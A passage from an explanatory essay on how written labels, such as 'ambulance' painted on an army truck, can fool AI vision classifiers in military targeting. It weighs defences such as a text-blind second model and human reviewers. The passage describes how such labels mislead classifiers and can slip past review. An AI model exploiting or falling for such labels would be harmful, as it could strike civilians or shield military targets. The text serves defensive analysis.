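| Ordinary bus | Civilian | Civilian |
| Bus with "missile launcher" written on it | Civilian | Military |
| Army truck carrying wounded, marked "ambulance" | Military | Protected |
| Army truck carrying shells, marked "ambulance" | Military | Protected |

The comparison exposes the false label on the bus, but it can't distinguish the real ambulance from the fake one, because the two trucks look alike and have the same word on them. For the trucks, it can only show that the classifier's answer depends on the writing, so that someone looks for other evidence, such as where the truck has been or whether anyone is unloading shells from it.

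One way to handle the disagreement is to let writing stop an attack but never start one. The system would flag a vehicle only if the text-blind model classified it as military and the reading model found no protective marking. If the text-blind model had the same basic error rates as the classifier in the worked example, the false labels on the 100 civilian vehicles would have no effect, and 83% of the flags would still be correct.

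The drawback is that an enemy could protect its trucks with false markings, and the system would lose useful clues such as the "Z" on Russian vehicles. This still seems the better way to err, since the law already presumes in favour of civilians when there is doubt. There appears to be no published test of this arrangement on vehicles.

The two models' errors are close to independent only when writing causes them. Both use images from the same camera, so a good dummy tank or a tyre-covered bomber could fool both.

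### The person who confirms the target

People can notice a false label, unlike faint pixel changes. Someone who sees a bus with "missile launcher" written on it will recognise it at once as a bus with writing on it. People's mistakes also have different causes from those of a contrastive model, so a second opinion from a person is valuable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reviewer rejects 90% of the false flags and 5% of the correct ones. In the example with text on civilian vehicles, the share of correct flags would rise from 57% to 93%.

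The opposing argument is that real reviewers may have only a few seconds and a blurry picture, or may see only a box on a map with the machine's label next to it. They then have little or no evidence besides the machine's label, so they can't give a real second opinion. If such a reviewer rejects 20% of the false flags instead of 90%, the share of correct flags rises only to 61%. Reviewers also don't see what the classifier leaves out, so a tank that passes as an ambulance may never reach them. Even with time and a good picture, a reviewer could be fooled by a well-made false ambulance, because people rely on lettering too.

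Each argument is right about a different procedure, so saying there is "a human in the loop" does little to resolve the disagreement. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the Arms Control Association points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

The procedure may also be changing. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and the doctrine now describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. If a person only monitors, the strike on the mislabelled bus goes ahead unless someone notices in time, whereas a distracted reviewer who had to approve each strike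 would delay it.

A small change to the screen could make the review more independent. The software could show the picture without a label, ask the reviewer to name the vehicle, and only then reveal the machine's answer. This would take longer per vehicle, and it wouldn't help if the picture were too poor to judge. But it would record each disagreement as a possible false label, which the testers could add to their list.
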